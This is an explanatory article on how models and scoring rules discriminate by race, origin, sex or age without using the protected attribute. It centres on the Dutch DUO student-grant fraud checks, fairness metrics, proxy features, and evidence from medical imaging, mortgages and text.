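# Hidden discrimination in data analytics when the analyst never uses the protected attribute

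## How can an analyst discriminate without using the protected attribute?

Hidden discrimination in data analytics is the unequal treatment of people by race, sex, age, origin or disability through a model or scoring rule that does not use that characteristic. These characteristics are called protected attributes because law and ethics restrict decisions based on them. To respect those restrictions, analysts usually leave protected attributes out of the features, the recorded facts about a person that a model uses to compute a score. Disparities between groups can remain because other features may correlate with the protected attribute, the data may describe some groups better than others, or officials may use the scores differently for different groups. This can happen with handwritten rules as well as machine learning.

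### The Dutch student-grant checks

One well-documented case involves three features and no machine learning. Students in the Netherlands receive a basic grant, which is larger for those who live away from their parents. In 2024, a vocational student living away from their parents got 296.51 euros a month instead of 90.85. Some students falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 to June 2023, the Education Executive Agency (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs, DUO), which pays the grants, scored recipients for the risk of this misuse and sent inspectors to some of their homes.

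Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* sets out the rules, which were simple. Every student got between 0 and 180 points. Younger students got more points, as did students registered close to their parents' address. DUO also weighted the score by type of education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. It sorted the scores into five risk categories, with a sixth for students whose risk it could not compute. Caseworkers then chose whom to visit from the list, using further criteria. A crowded address or lodging with relatives counted in favour of a visit, and living in student housing counted against one.

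DUO kept no record of where students or their parents came from. In June 2023 a group of Dutch journalists reported that, according to 32 lawyers whose clients had appealed against DUO's decisions, 367 of 376 clients (97.6 percent) had a migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born abroad. The figure was rough, because the lawyers themselves judged who belonged to the group and people who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of people with a risk score. But these flaws could not easily explain such a high share, and the education minister immediately stopped the risk scoring and ordered random checks instead.

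The ministry hired the consultancy PwC, which had to use migration figures by postcode. PwC thought it plausible that applicants in neighbourhoods with many migrants had received more checks than their risk scores warranted. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* gives one explanation: caseworkers thought fraud less likely in student houses, and students with a migration background live in them less often. On 1 March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

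Firm figures followed in May, when the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, supplied group totals on the origin of more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, traces them through each stage of the checks. Of the 248,650 recipients in February 2014, 22 percent had a non-European migration background. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were

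- 2.0 times as likely to land in a high-risk category,
- 6.2 times as likely to be on the caseworkers' list for a check,
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found no misuse.

Education and distance explain the first of these ratios. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3 percent of those at the two lowest vocational levels and 13.2 percent of those at university. They made up about 42 percent of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1 percent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age worked in their favour, since they were older on average and older students scored lower, but this did not cancel the effect of education and distance.

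By 2019, the high-risk ratio had fallen to 0.9. Most recipients were then vocational students, because the government had replaced the grant with a loan for new students in higher education. Many students born outside Europe were in the "unknown" category because DUO had no address for either parent. Caseworkers still chose students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often. So the same scoring rule can produce a large disparity in one population and none in another, and an audit of one year is weak evidence about the next.

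The data also cannot show whether real misuse differed between the groups, because the random samples were too small and the misuse that DUO recorded depended on whom it had visited. Algorithm Audit attributes much of the misuse found among students with a non-European background to heavier checking of that group.

DUO would have struggled to defend its criteria as accurate. Its developers had relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International. Random checks from 2014 and 2017 later made it possible to test the criteria, and the education minister reported the results to parliament in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024). Age and type of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education.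 In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification for the criteria and noted that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that DUO had not registered students' migration background but had registered other data that could be used to tell them apart.

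Redress has cost far more than an evaluation would have. In October 2024 a court threw out the evidence from one home visit because the selection behind it was discriminatory. The minister expected other courts to follow and decided to reverse every fine and clawback since 2012, for about 10,000 students. This cost 47 million euros, plus 14 million for administration, and repayments began in September 2025. In April 2026 the state accepted liability for further damage. Under the plan in Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), students who had lost money get an offer of 2,000 euros plus interest, and about 12,000 who had a visit without financial consequences get 500 euros. This second scheme will cost about 80 million euros, about half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. Students who did cheat also receive the money, because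 the evidence against them was unlawful too.

DUO is now building a new selection system, which the minister has promised to submit to independent review. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reported in June 2026 that a state commission on discrimination and racism would prefer the government to stop data-driven profiling altogether and check people at random, or check everyone.

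### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute; American lawyers call it disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the United States, arises from a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The Netherlands has supplied an example of each. In the childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021, the tax authority's fraud model contained the criterion "non-Dutch nationality", and Amnesty International classed this as direct discrimination. DUO's rule contained nothing of the kind. (It did contain age, which many laws protect, but the complaint against DUO concerned origin.)

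Indirect discrimination does not require bad intentions. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials had caused the disparity, and pointed out that work instructions alone can produce one. But it did not investigate why the caseworkers' choices were so lopsided, so prejudice remains possible.

Under the policy computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, the analyst leaves the protected attribute out of the model and does nothing more. The policy is attractive because anyone can verify it by reading the list of features, and the organisation need not hold sensitive data. In 2023 members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, asked the minister whether it was naive to think that ethnicity played no role merely because the algorithm did not contain it, and the DUO figures show that their doubt was justified.

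Unawareness also prevents the organisation from seeing how its results differ between groups. DUO could not have calculated the ratios above from its own files. Amnesty International lists warnings from DUO's own employees and from lawyers, going back to 2010, which DUO did not investigate properly. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues are therefore too kind to DUO when they write, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for more than ten years. Missing data made the warnings harder to confirm, but DUO could have asked Statistics Netherlands for group totals years earlier.

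The idea that a neutral criterion can substitute for a forbidden one is much older than data science. In the 1930s, US federal housing agencies graded neighbourhoods by lending risk, marked the worst grade in red on their maps, and counted Black residents as a reason for a bad grade. A bank could then refuse loans by neighbourhood, a practice known as redlining, without asking an applicant's race. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini brought the problem into computer science in *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008). They showed how a rule that mentions only a postcode, combined with background knowledge of who lives there, can amount to a rule about race. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork and colleagues argued that ignoring the attribute is not an adequate safeguard, partly because the other features often hold enough information to reconstruct it, a problem called redundant encoding.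 They proposed instead that a system should treat similar people similarly, which requires a measure of who is similar for the task at hand. Barocas and Selbst extended the argument to law in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), where they examined how each stage of a data-mining project could disadvantage a protected group.

### Where discrimination can enter a project

Most analytics projects go through the same six steps, although the analyst may take some of them without noticing. DUO's scoring rule fits these steps even though nobody trained a model.

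| Step | What DUO did | How a group can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, the recorded outcome to predict | Aimed at misuse of the grant, but reasoned from who usually lives at home | The recorded outcome matches what the analyst cares about better for one group than for another |
| Collecting data | Relied on developers' experience instead of validated research | The data miss some groups, or describe them less accurately |
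| Choosing features | Took age, distance and type of education | A feature acts as a proxy, standing in for the protected attribute |
| Fitting the model | Set the weights by hand | The weights repeat old assumptions or past decisions |
| Setting a threshold | Treated the top two risk categories as high risk | The cut-off falls where it catches many more people from one group |
| Acting on the scores | Let caseworkers choose whom to visit | People and procedures add a disparity of their own |

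The reasoning behind the first row is wrong. DUO gave vocational students and younger students more points because it believed they move out less often. But it was scoring only students who had registered at an address of their own. Even if few 18-year-olds leave home, those who claim to have left are not necessarily lying more often than 23-year-olds who claim the same. The random samples later exposed this gap between how often students move out and how often they falsely claim to have done so.

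The caseworkers' selection, in the last row, added the most to the disparity. In 2014 students with a non-European background made up 22 percent of recipients, 36.0 percent of those the rule rated high risk, and 63.2 percent of those caseworkers picked for a check. Even within the high-risk categories, caseworkers were 5.5 times as likely to pick them as to pick students of Dutch origin. Human review, which organisations often present as a safeguard against a biased algorithm, made the disparity worse at DUO, and an audit of only the three features would have missed the larger part of the problem.

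### Three ways to compare outcomes

Saying that a system disadvantages a group requires choosing what to compare. Here, A is the group, S is the score, D = 1 means a decision to check someone, and Y = 1 means actual misuse. Three comparisons are the most common in the literature.

Equal selection rates, which computer scientists also call demographic parity, mean that the same share of each group is checked, so P(D = 1 | A) is the same for every group. Measuring this doesn't require knowing who really misused the grant. Holstege and colleagues, who later used DUO's data to test a clustering tool that works without records of origin, chose this measure because European law on indirect discrimination concerns the adverse effect on groups.

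Equal error rates require the system to make mistakes equally often in each group. The false-positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A), is the share of honest students who get a check. The false-negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A), is the share of cheating students who are not checked. The threefold difference in visits that found no misuse is close to a comparison of false-positive rates, but calculating those rates requires dividing by the number of honest students in each group, which nobody knows.

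Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to, so P(Y = 1 | S, A) should not depend on A. For example, if 10 percent of Dutch-origin students with 120 points misuse the grant, the rate among other students with 120 points should also be 10 percent. DUO's data cannot be used to check this either, because they do not include a large enough random sample.

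These requirements can conflict. Suppose a score divides two groups of 100 students each into high and low risk, and in both groups half of the high-risk students and a tenth of the low-risk students misuse the grant, so the score is calibrated. If 40 students in the first group and 10 in the second are high-risk, and the agency checks all of them, the selection rates are 40 and 10 percent. Those checks include 20 of the 74 honest students in the first group, or 27 percent, and 5 of the 86 in the second, or 6 percent. An analyst could truthfully call this system fair because the score is calibrated, even though the two groups have very unequal selection rates and very unequal shares of honest students checked.

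Practitioners often compare selection rates using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7.

The adverse impact ratio can mislead when nearly everyone gets the favourable decision. By Algorithm Audit's figures for 2014, caseworkers picked roughly 3.2 percent of students with a non-European background for a check and 0.5 percent of students of Dutch origin. If not being checked counts as the favourable decision, 96.8 and 99.5 percent of the two groups received it, and the ratio is 0.97, which looks harmless. Comparing the rates of being checked instead gives a ratio of 6.2.

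## How does a model recover an attribute it was never given?

DUO's developers chose distance and education by hand, and those criteria happened to track students' origin. Software that learns a model from data can find such features without anyone looking for them. For this to happen, the features must together contain information about who belongs to the group, and that information must help predict the target. The first condition is the redundant encoding that Dwork and colleagues warned about.

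Analysts who have data on the protected attribute can test the first condition by training a second model to predict the attribute from the other features, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) does. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model separates the groups perfectly.

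### Weak signals add up

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population, and some trait, such as shopping at a particular supermarket, is 1.5 times as common inside the group as outside it. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone has the trait multiplies the odds that they belong to the group by 1.5. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and rise to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for a shopper at that supermarket. That is a probability of 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 percent, so the trait alone is a poor basis for guessing anyone's group.

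Now take someone with ten such traits:

0.25 × 1.5¹⁰ = 0.25 × 57.7 = 14.4, and 14.4 / 15.4 = 93.5 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the traits are independent within each group, so that among members, for example, having one trait doesn't change the chance of having another. Real features such as postcode and income carry some of the same information, so ten real features reveal less than ten independent ones.

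If 60 percent of members and 40 percent of everyone else have each trait, only 0.6 percent of members have all ten. Each missing trait multiplies the odds of membership by 0.4 / 0.6, which cancels one trait that is present. Someone with seven of the ten has a 56 percent chance of belonging to the group, and someone with three has a 5 percent chance. But many datasets have hundreds of features. With 100 such traits, a typical member has 60 and lacks 40, which leaves a net 20. The odds grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, about 3,300, and the probability reaches 99.9 percent, although no single trait would look suspicious.

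Even simple models can do this calculation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each trait adds a fixed amount to the log of the odds. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, also gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features.

Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that weak signals of race can add up in data from American intensive care units. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, then tried to tell the two groups apart using four vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. Typical values were almost the same, with a median heart rate of 87 in one group and 84 in the other, but a model that combined many small decision trees reached an AUC of 0.74.

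Part of the signal about race came from the pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Hospitals can also measure oxygen directly in an artery. The AUC for predicting race was 0.72 using heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, but fell to 0.60 when arterial readings replaced the oximeter's. Earlier research had shown that skin colour affects pulse oximeters, so their readings contain some information about race even though doctors treat them as purely physiological.

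### Two features that reveal the group only together

A feature can also look completely unrelated to the group and still help to identify it. Suppose that half of all applicants apply online and half by post, and that, independently of this, half apply in spring and half in autumn. Who belongs to the group depends on the combination:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Group | Everyone else |
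| By post | Everyone else | Group |

Half of all applicants belong to the group, and the share is the same among those who apply online, by post, in spring or in autumn. Each feature alone therefore gives no information about membership, and its correlation with membership is exactly zero. But the two features together determine membership with certainty.

A simple proxy is a single feature that reveals the protected attribute, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveals it only in combination. Ceccon and colleagues give names on a résumé as an example of a simple proxy and browsing history as an example of a complex one.

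Group membership depends on the interaction between the two features. If X₁ is 1 for online applicants and X₂ is 1 for spring applicants, and each is 0 otherwise, then membership equals 1 − X₁ − X₂ + 2X₁X₂. A regression that only gives each feature its own weight has no product term, so it cannot recover the group. A decision tree can, because it splits applicants by channel and then splits each half by season. Neural networks can learn the same pattern.

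Pure cases like this must be rare, and it's easy to mistake other effects for interactions. In the intensive care data, logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.61 on the same four vital signs, against 0.74 for the trees. It reached 0.73 when Velichkovska and colleagues gave it only the heart rate, the breathing rate and the oximeter readings. Interactions could explain the low score, but too many noisy features for 1,688 patients would explain it just as well.

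### How an irrelevant trait turns into a penalty

So far the features only contain information about the group. The next example shows why training would put it to use.

A company trains a model on its managers' past ratings of staff. The staff fall into two groups, A and B, which are equally large and equally good at the job, but the managers took 10 points off everyone in group A. The company removes group membership from the data but keeps a trait unrelated to merit, such as having attended a certain school, that 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B share.

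Among people with the trait, 80 percent belong to group A, so managers took an average of 8 points off them. Among people without it, 20 percent belong to group A, so the average deduction is 2 points. A regression of the ratings on the trait alone therefore gives the trait a coefficient of −6. The model's predictions contain an average deduction of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points for group A and 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 points for group B. The model therefore rates group A 3.6 points lower on average, although the two groups are equally good.

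This model has no variable for the group, and nobody had to intend to discriminate. The regression software selected the coefficient with the smallest average squared error. Ignoring the trait would mean assuming the same 5-point deduction for everyone and being wrong by 5 points each time, which is a squared error of 25. A coefficient of −6 lowers the average to 16. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019) explain in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* that correlated features take the place of the missing attribute because that lowers the error. Economists have long known this as omitted-variable bias. When an analyst leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the regression assigns part of its effect to whatever correlates with it.

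The penalty also moves to other people. The model deducts 8 points from members of group B who have the trait, although their managers deducted none. Members of group A without the trait lose 2 points instead of the 10 their managers deducted.

The general formula takes a few lines. Let A be 1 for members of the penalised group and 0 for others, let d be the penalty and let Z be the trait. If merit is unrelated to both A and Z, the coefficient is

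b = d × Cov(A, Z) / Var(Z).

In the example the covariance is 0.15 and the variance is 0.25, so b = −10 × 0.6 = −6. The gap between the groups' average predictions is b times the difference in how common the trait is, and that difference equals Cov(A, Z) / Var(A). Multiplying the two gives

gap = d × Cov(A, Z)² / (Var(Z) × Var(A)) = d × r²,

where r is the correlation between the trait and the group. Here r is 0.6, r² is 0.36, and 36 percent of the original penalty survives.

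With several features, r² becomes R², the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on all the features can explain. Each past rating is merit plus d × A, so a regression that predicts ratings from features unrelated to merit can only form the best linear estimate of A and multiply it by d. On average, that estimate is exactly R² higher for members than for outsiders, so the average gap in predicted ratings is d × R². Adding a feature can never lower R² in the data used to fit the model, and if the features determine A completely, R² is 1 and the full penalty returns.

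If every trait is as common as the one above, and the traits are independent within each group, k of them give an R² of 9k / (16 + 9k):

| Number of traits | Points lost per trait | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

Each coefficient shrinks as the gap approaches 10. With twenty traits, no single trait takes a full point from anyone, but together they reproduce 92 percent of what the managers did.

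If d is zero, the gap is zero too, however well the features encode the group, so proxies create a gap only when the target differs between groups. This fits the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues, who injected several kinds of bias into seven datasets and found that proxies combined with biased targets could do far more harm than having too few members of the group in the training data. The formula is the same whether the 10 points reflect prejudice or a real difference in performance, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. If the company had included group membership in the regression, its coefficient would have been −10 and the trait's would have been zero, and one of the repairs makes use of this.

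Real data often include biased past decisions and inputs that correlate with the protected attribute. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) examines American mortgage applications, where the recorded decisions can include refusals of creditworthy people, and finds that models trained on such decisions can replicate the bias. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) use the term "proxy effect" for the influence of race through correlated inputs. They studied the algorithms that estimate which defendants in New York City can safely await trial at home, and found that nearly all the inputs correlate with race.

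### Race in medical images

The best-known demonstration of redundant encoding comes from radiology. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which most doctors believed nobody could do. They trained the networks on scans labelled with self-reported race and tested them on new patients, including patients from other hospitals. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for x-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

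The researchers then looked for the source of the signal and failed to find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks still recognised race in patients with no visible disease, and after the researchers removed bone-density information. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Many weak signals spread across the image would produce this pattern, but the researchers didn't identify them.

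Those networks learned from race labels, which a diagnostic model doesn't have. An experiment in *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, bears more directly on unawareness. The researchers took a network that had learned only to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. This method, known as probing, tests what information the frozen layers hold. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86. The same test on a network that had learned only to recognise individual patients gave an AUC of 0.83.

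Later models hold the information too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, probed CheXzero, a model trained on chest x-rays and their reports without demographic labels. On 480 x-rays balanced by race, sex and age, it separated Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists did little better than chance. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found AUCs for race of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78 in three image encoders, networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use. The 0.76 came from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder not designed for medicine. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the finding to models that diagnose eye and skin disease.

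Models do not always predict race well from medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos but predict race poorly, and that the race predictions transfer badly between hospitals. Those predictions seem to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,296 chest x-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66, which they suspect was due to its training method.

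A successful probe also doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which models for a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If diagnostic training had rewarded using race, one would expect the diagnostic models to encode it more strongly than that network.

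To show that a model uses the attribute, researchers have to change how strongly the model encodes it and see how the results change. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* did this with 125 versions of a classifier for enlarged hearts. The difference in error rates between Black and White patients had a correlation of 0.47 with how strongly a version encoded race.

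Askari and Golnari erased the demographic information that a linear model could read and measured how often the system called a sick patient healthy. The gap in this rate between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points in one encoder and from 13.6 to 10.1 in another. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points in the first encoder, but the margin of error included no change, and the gap hardly moved in the second. So those diagnoses drew on age, but the evidence that they drew on race is weaker. The erasure was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe still recovered race from the second encoder with an AUC of 0.67.

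*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason for caution about blaming the encoders. The study tested 117 chest x-ray models at two hospitals that record race. No model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another, but 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other had false-positive rates that differed significantly between racial groups. The pattern was the same with an untrained encoder, whose weights were random. Random weights still pass on information from the image, so race may still play a part, but no encoder had to learn it beforehand.

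### Race in mortgage data

A more flexible model can hurt a group without recovering who belongs to it. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) separated this effect from the effect of recovering group membership in *Predictably Unequal?*, using 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years, first with logistic regression and then with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

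Recovering a left-out attribute is called triangulation. Suppose two groups have the same average income, but incomes in one of them are more often very low or very high, and that group defaults more often at every income. A straight line through the data cannot separate the groups, but a curve can, by predicting more defaults at both extremes. A curve can also fit better without triangulation, if group makes no difference to default but the true relationship between income and default is itself curved. A random forest then follows that relationship more closely than a line can, and a group with unusual incomes gains or loses as a result.

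Triangulation was possible because the ordinary loan features predicted whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, with an AUC of 0.748 in the regression and 0.753 in the forest. Fuster and colleagues call the forest "strikingly better" at this. That overstates a difference of 0.005 in AUC, although the share of variation explained rose from 6 to 8 percent.

To test whether triangulation explained the forest's better predictions, they added race to the regression. If the forest had gained its advantage by reconstructing race, this should have closed most of the gap, but it did not. In a version of the regression that sorted income and credit scores into bands, adding race raised the AUC for default from 0.8569 to 0.8573, while the forest reached 0.8634 without race. Flexibility accounted for between 69 and 98 percent of the total improvement, and usually for about 90 percent, depending on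 the measure of accuracy and on which change came first.

In the formula above, R² was well over zero but d was small. Once a lender knows the other features, race adds little to a prediction of default, so a model gains little accuracy by recovering it. The split concerns only accuracy, however, and an adjustment that hardly changes overall accuracy can still move one group's scores and so change the gap between groups.

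The forest was more likely than the regression to rate Black and Hispanic borrowers as high risk. In a simulated loan market, it increased the share of Black applicants who got a loan from 77.7 to 79.3 percent, but their interest rates became more unequal.

### Age, gender and origin in text

A cover letter or chat message contains hundreds of weak signals about its writer in its vocabulary, spelling, tone and subject. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) converted Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple models, logistic regressions and decision trees, to predict facts about the writers. The models often did better than a naive guess. Gender and age were easier to predict than personality, and success depended on the comment's topic.

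*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) treats it as well established that large language models can infer attributes they were never given, without special training. It also describes a 2025 experiment by Wyss and Overdorf on software that identifies the author of a social media post. When the true author was among the candidates, they measured no demographic bias. When they removed the true author, so that every answer was wrong, the software tended to pick someone from the same demographic group. It had learned to detect group membership even though its task was to identify individuals.

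*DAIQ* (2025) tests whether a language model will guess a user's demographics without evidence. It gives the model a question with no demographic cues and prompts it to infer the asker's gender, race or social class. The right response is to decline, and the test counts any guess as overreach, even a correct one. Because the prompt asks for a guess, the test measures what a model will infer on request, which may differ from what it does when it scores a job application.

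Wrong guesses can also do harm. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading language models on texts whose style went against the stereotype for the writer's age. The models misjudged who had written them, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and asking them for explanations did not correct the mistake. A model that relies on style will usually be right, because formal writing and older authors often go together in ordinary text. But a teenager who writes formally is in the same position as the members of group B who went to the wrong school.

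## When is a neutral feature a proxy?

People who call a feature a proxy are usually objecting to its use. If a bank may not use race, and postcode is a proxy for race, then it seems the bank should not use postcode either, or should at least have to justify using it. But people who agree that proxies are a problem often disagree about which features are proxies.

Under the simplest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions that lawyers and computer scientists use and finds this one very broad, because almost any interesting feature correlates at least weakly with an attribute such as race. The strength of the correlation also depends on who is in the data. A feature could correlate strongly with race in the United States, not at all in Georgia, and strongly again in Atlanta.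 How much a feature reveals also depends on the other features available. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant if you also know which country they live in.

Counting only strong correlations doesn't solve the problem. Sickle cell anaemia is an inherited blood disease caused by a gene variant that is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the result of a test for the variant correlates with race. But a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is relying on the disease's cause. Tschantz finds it odd to call this proxy discrimination, however strong the correlation.

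A useful definition therefore needs something more. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the proposals into three families, which rely on statistics, on the history behind a feature, or on the intentions of whoever uses it. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, although the law forbids the insurer to use genetic information. (In the United States, federal law forbids this to health insurers and employers, while the rules for life insurers vary by state.)
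- A bank's model predicts repayment from postcode. It has no data on race, but it turns away a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.
- A hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges.
- A state gives military veterans priority for government jobs at a time when nearly all veterans are men.

### Controlling for the protected attribute

Two law professors, Prince and Schwarcz, give the best-known statistical definition in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They write that a neutral rule that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination if the rule is useful at least partly because it harms that group. A model can meet this condition even if nobody acts out of malice. The insurer's model charges members of the Facebook group more because they are more likely to carry the gene, and people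 with the gene make more claims. If the insurer added everyone's genetic test results to the model, group membership would probably stop predicting claims.

Analysts can test whether a feature is a proxy by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the feature still predicts the target. The school feature in the earlier example of biased managers fails this test completely, because adding group membership would have removed its effect. In 2017, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum applied the same idea to credit scores, which American car insurers use to set premiums. Critics describe these scores as a proxy for income and race, but the study found that one insurer's scores did not act as a proxy for income.

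The test can also show which of two attributes a feature is a proxy for. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the insurance case, the Facebook group campaigns for African Americans to get better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Higher premiums for its members would fall disproportionately on African Americans. But membership would probably predict claims just as well after the insurer controlled for race, so it is a proxy for genes, not race.

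This definition explains what is wrong with the insurer's model. Laws against genetic discrimination protect people from higher prices even though their genes do predict claims. An insurer that recovers the genes from Facebook data can charge much the same prices as it would without those laws. Prince and Schwarcz expect this to happen whenever a forbidden attribute predicts the target in a way that no permitted data can capture more directly. Banning the obvious proxies then only leads the software to use less obvious ones, such as television viewing or spending habits.

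Better data can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on proxies. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more safely than young men. As insurers collect data on sudden braking, inferring a driver's sex improves their predictions less. Huntington's disease is a harder case, because anyone with enough repeats in a particular gene will develop it, and no other measurement predicts who will. More data can only improve a model's predictions of who has those repeats.

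Hellman's objection to this definition is the postcode case. Postcode predicts repayment partly because it tracks wealth and income, so it would go on predicting repayment after the bank controlled for race. On her reading, Prince and Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from the attribute, which would clear postcode. Their formal definition is looser than that, since it says "at least in part". The difference matters, as an invented example shows. Black borrowers make up 60 percent of the bank's customers in one postcode and 20 percent in another, and the default rates are:

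| | First postcode | Second postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Other borrowers | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| All borrowers | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Without data on race, living in the first postcode adds 4 points to a borrower's predicted risk. Adding race to the model reduces this to 3 points, so a quarter of the postcode's effect came from race. Postcode is therefore a proxy on the loose reading but not on the strict one. The loose reading has much of the breadth that made correlation a poor definition, because the coefficients of most features will change a little when an analyst adds race. Someone has to decide how large a change makes a feature a proxy.

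Whether a feature counts as a proxy can also depend on the regression method the software uses. Ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, splits the weight equally between a feature and the protected attribute if they predict the target equally well. Tschantz points out that an auditor could then conclude that either one is a proxy for the other, depending on which they started with. Lasso regression, which drops some features altogether, might keep either one.

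If a model gives graduates of women's colleges lower scores because past managers rated women lower, adding sex to the model should remove the penalty, so attendance is a proxy for sex. Veteran status is not a proxy by this definition, because the state wanted to reward military service, and veteran status identifies the people who served whether or not the analyst knows their sex.

### The history behind the link

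*Defining Disparate Treatment* (Hellman, 2023) proposes and then criticises a different definition, under which a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Controlling for race does not test the second condition. Postcode meets both conditions in American cities, where redlining helped to determine who lives where. It is still a proxy if the bank shows that it predicts repayment through wealth, because past discrimination also helps to explain why wealth differs by race.

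The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson holds a similar view in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, but does not require the feature to correlate with the protected attribute today. On her definition, as quoted by Hellman, a feature is a proxy if it picks out certain people because of a causal chain "initiated by acts of discrimination" against the protected group. For example, decades of refused loans might have left a neighbourhood's housing in poor repair, while its residents now have the same racial mix as the rest of the city. A bank that still avoids the area because of its housing would seem to be using a proxy for race on Johnson's definition, even though it turns away no more Black applicants than a random choice would.

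On this view, the other two features linked to sex are also proxies. Women's colleges grew up largely because other colleges refused to admit women, and veterans were mostly men because the armed forces kept women out of most positions. But the Facebook group is a serious problem for this view. People with a genetic disease would want to meet each other even in a society that had never treated them badly. The view therefore implies that membership is not a proxy for their genes, even though the insurer's model defeats the purpose of a ban on genetic discrimination about as directly as a model can.

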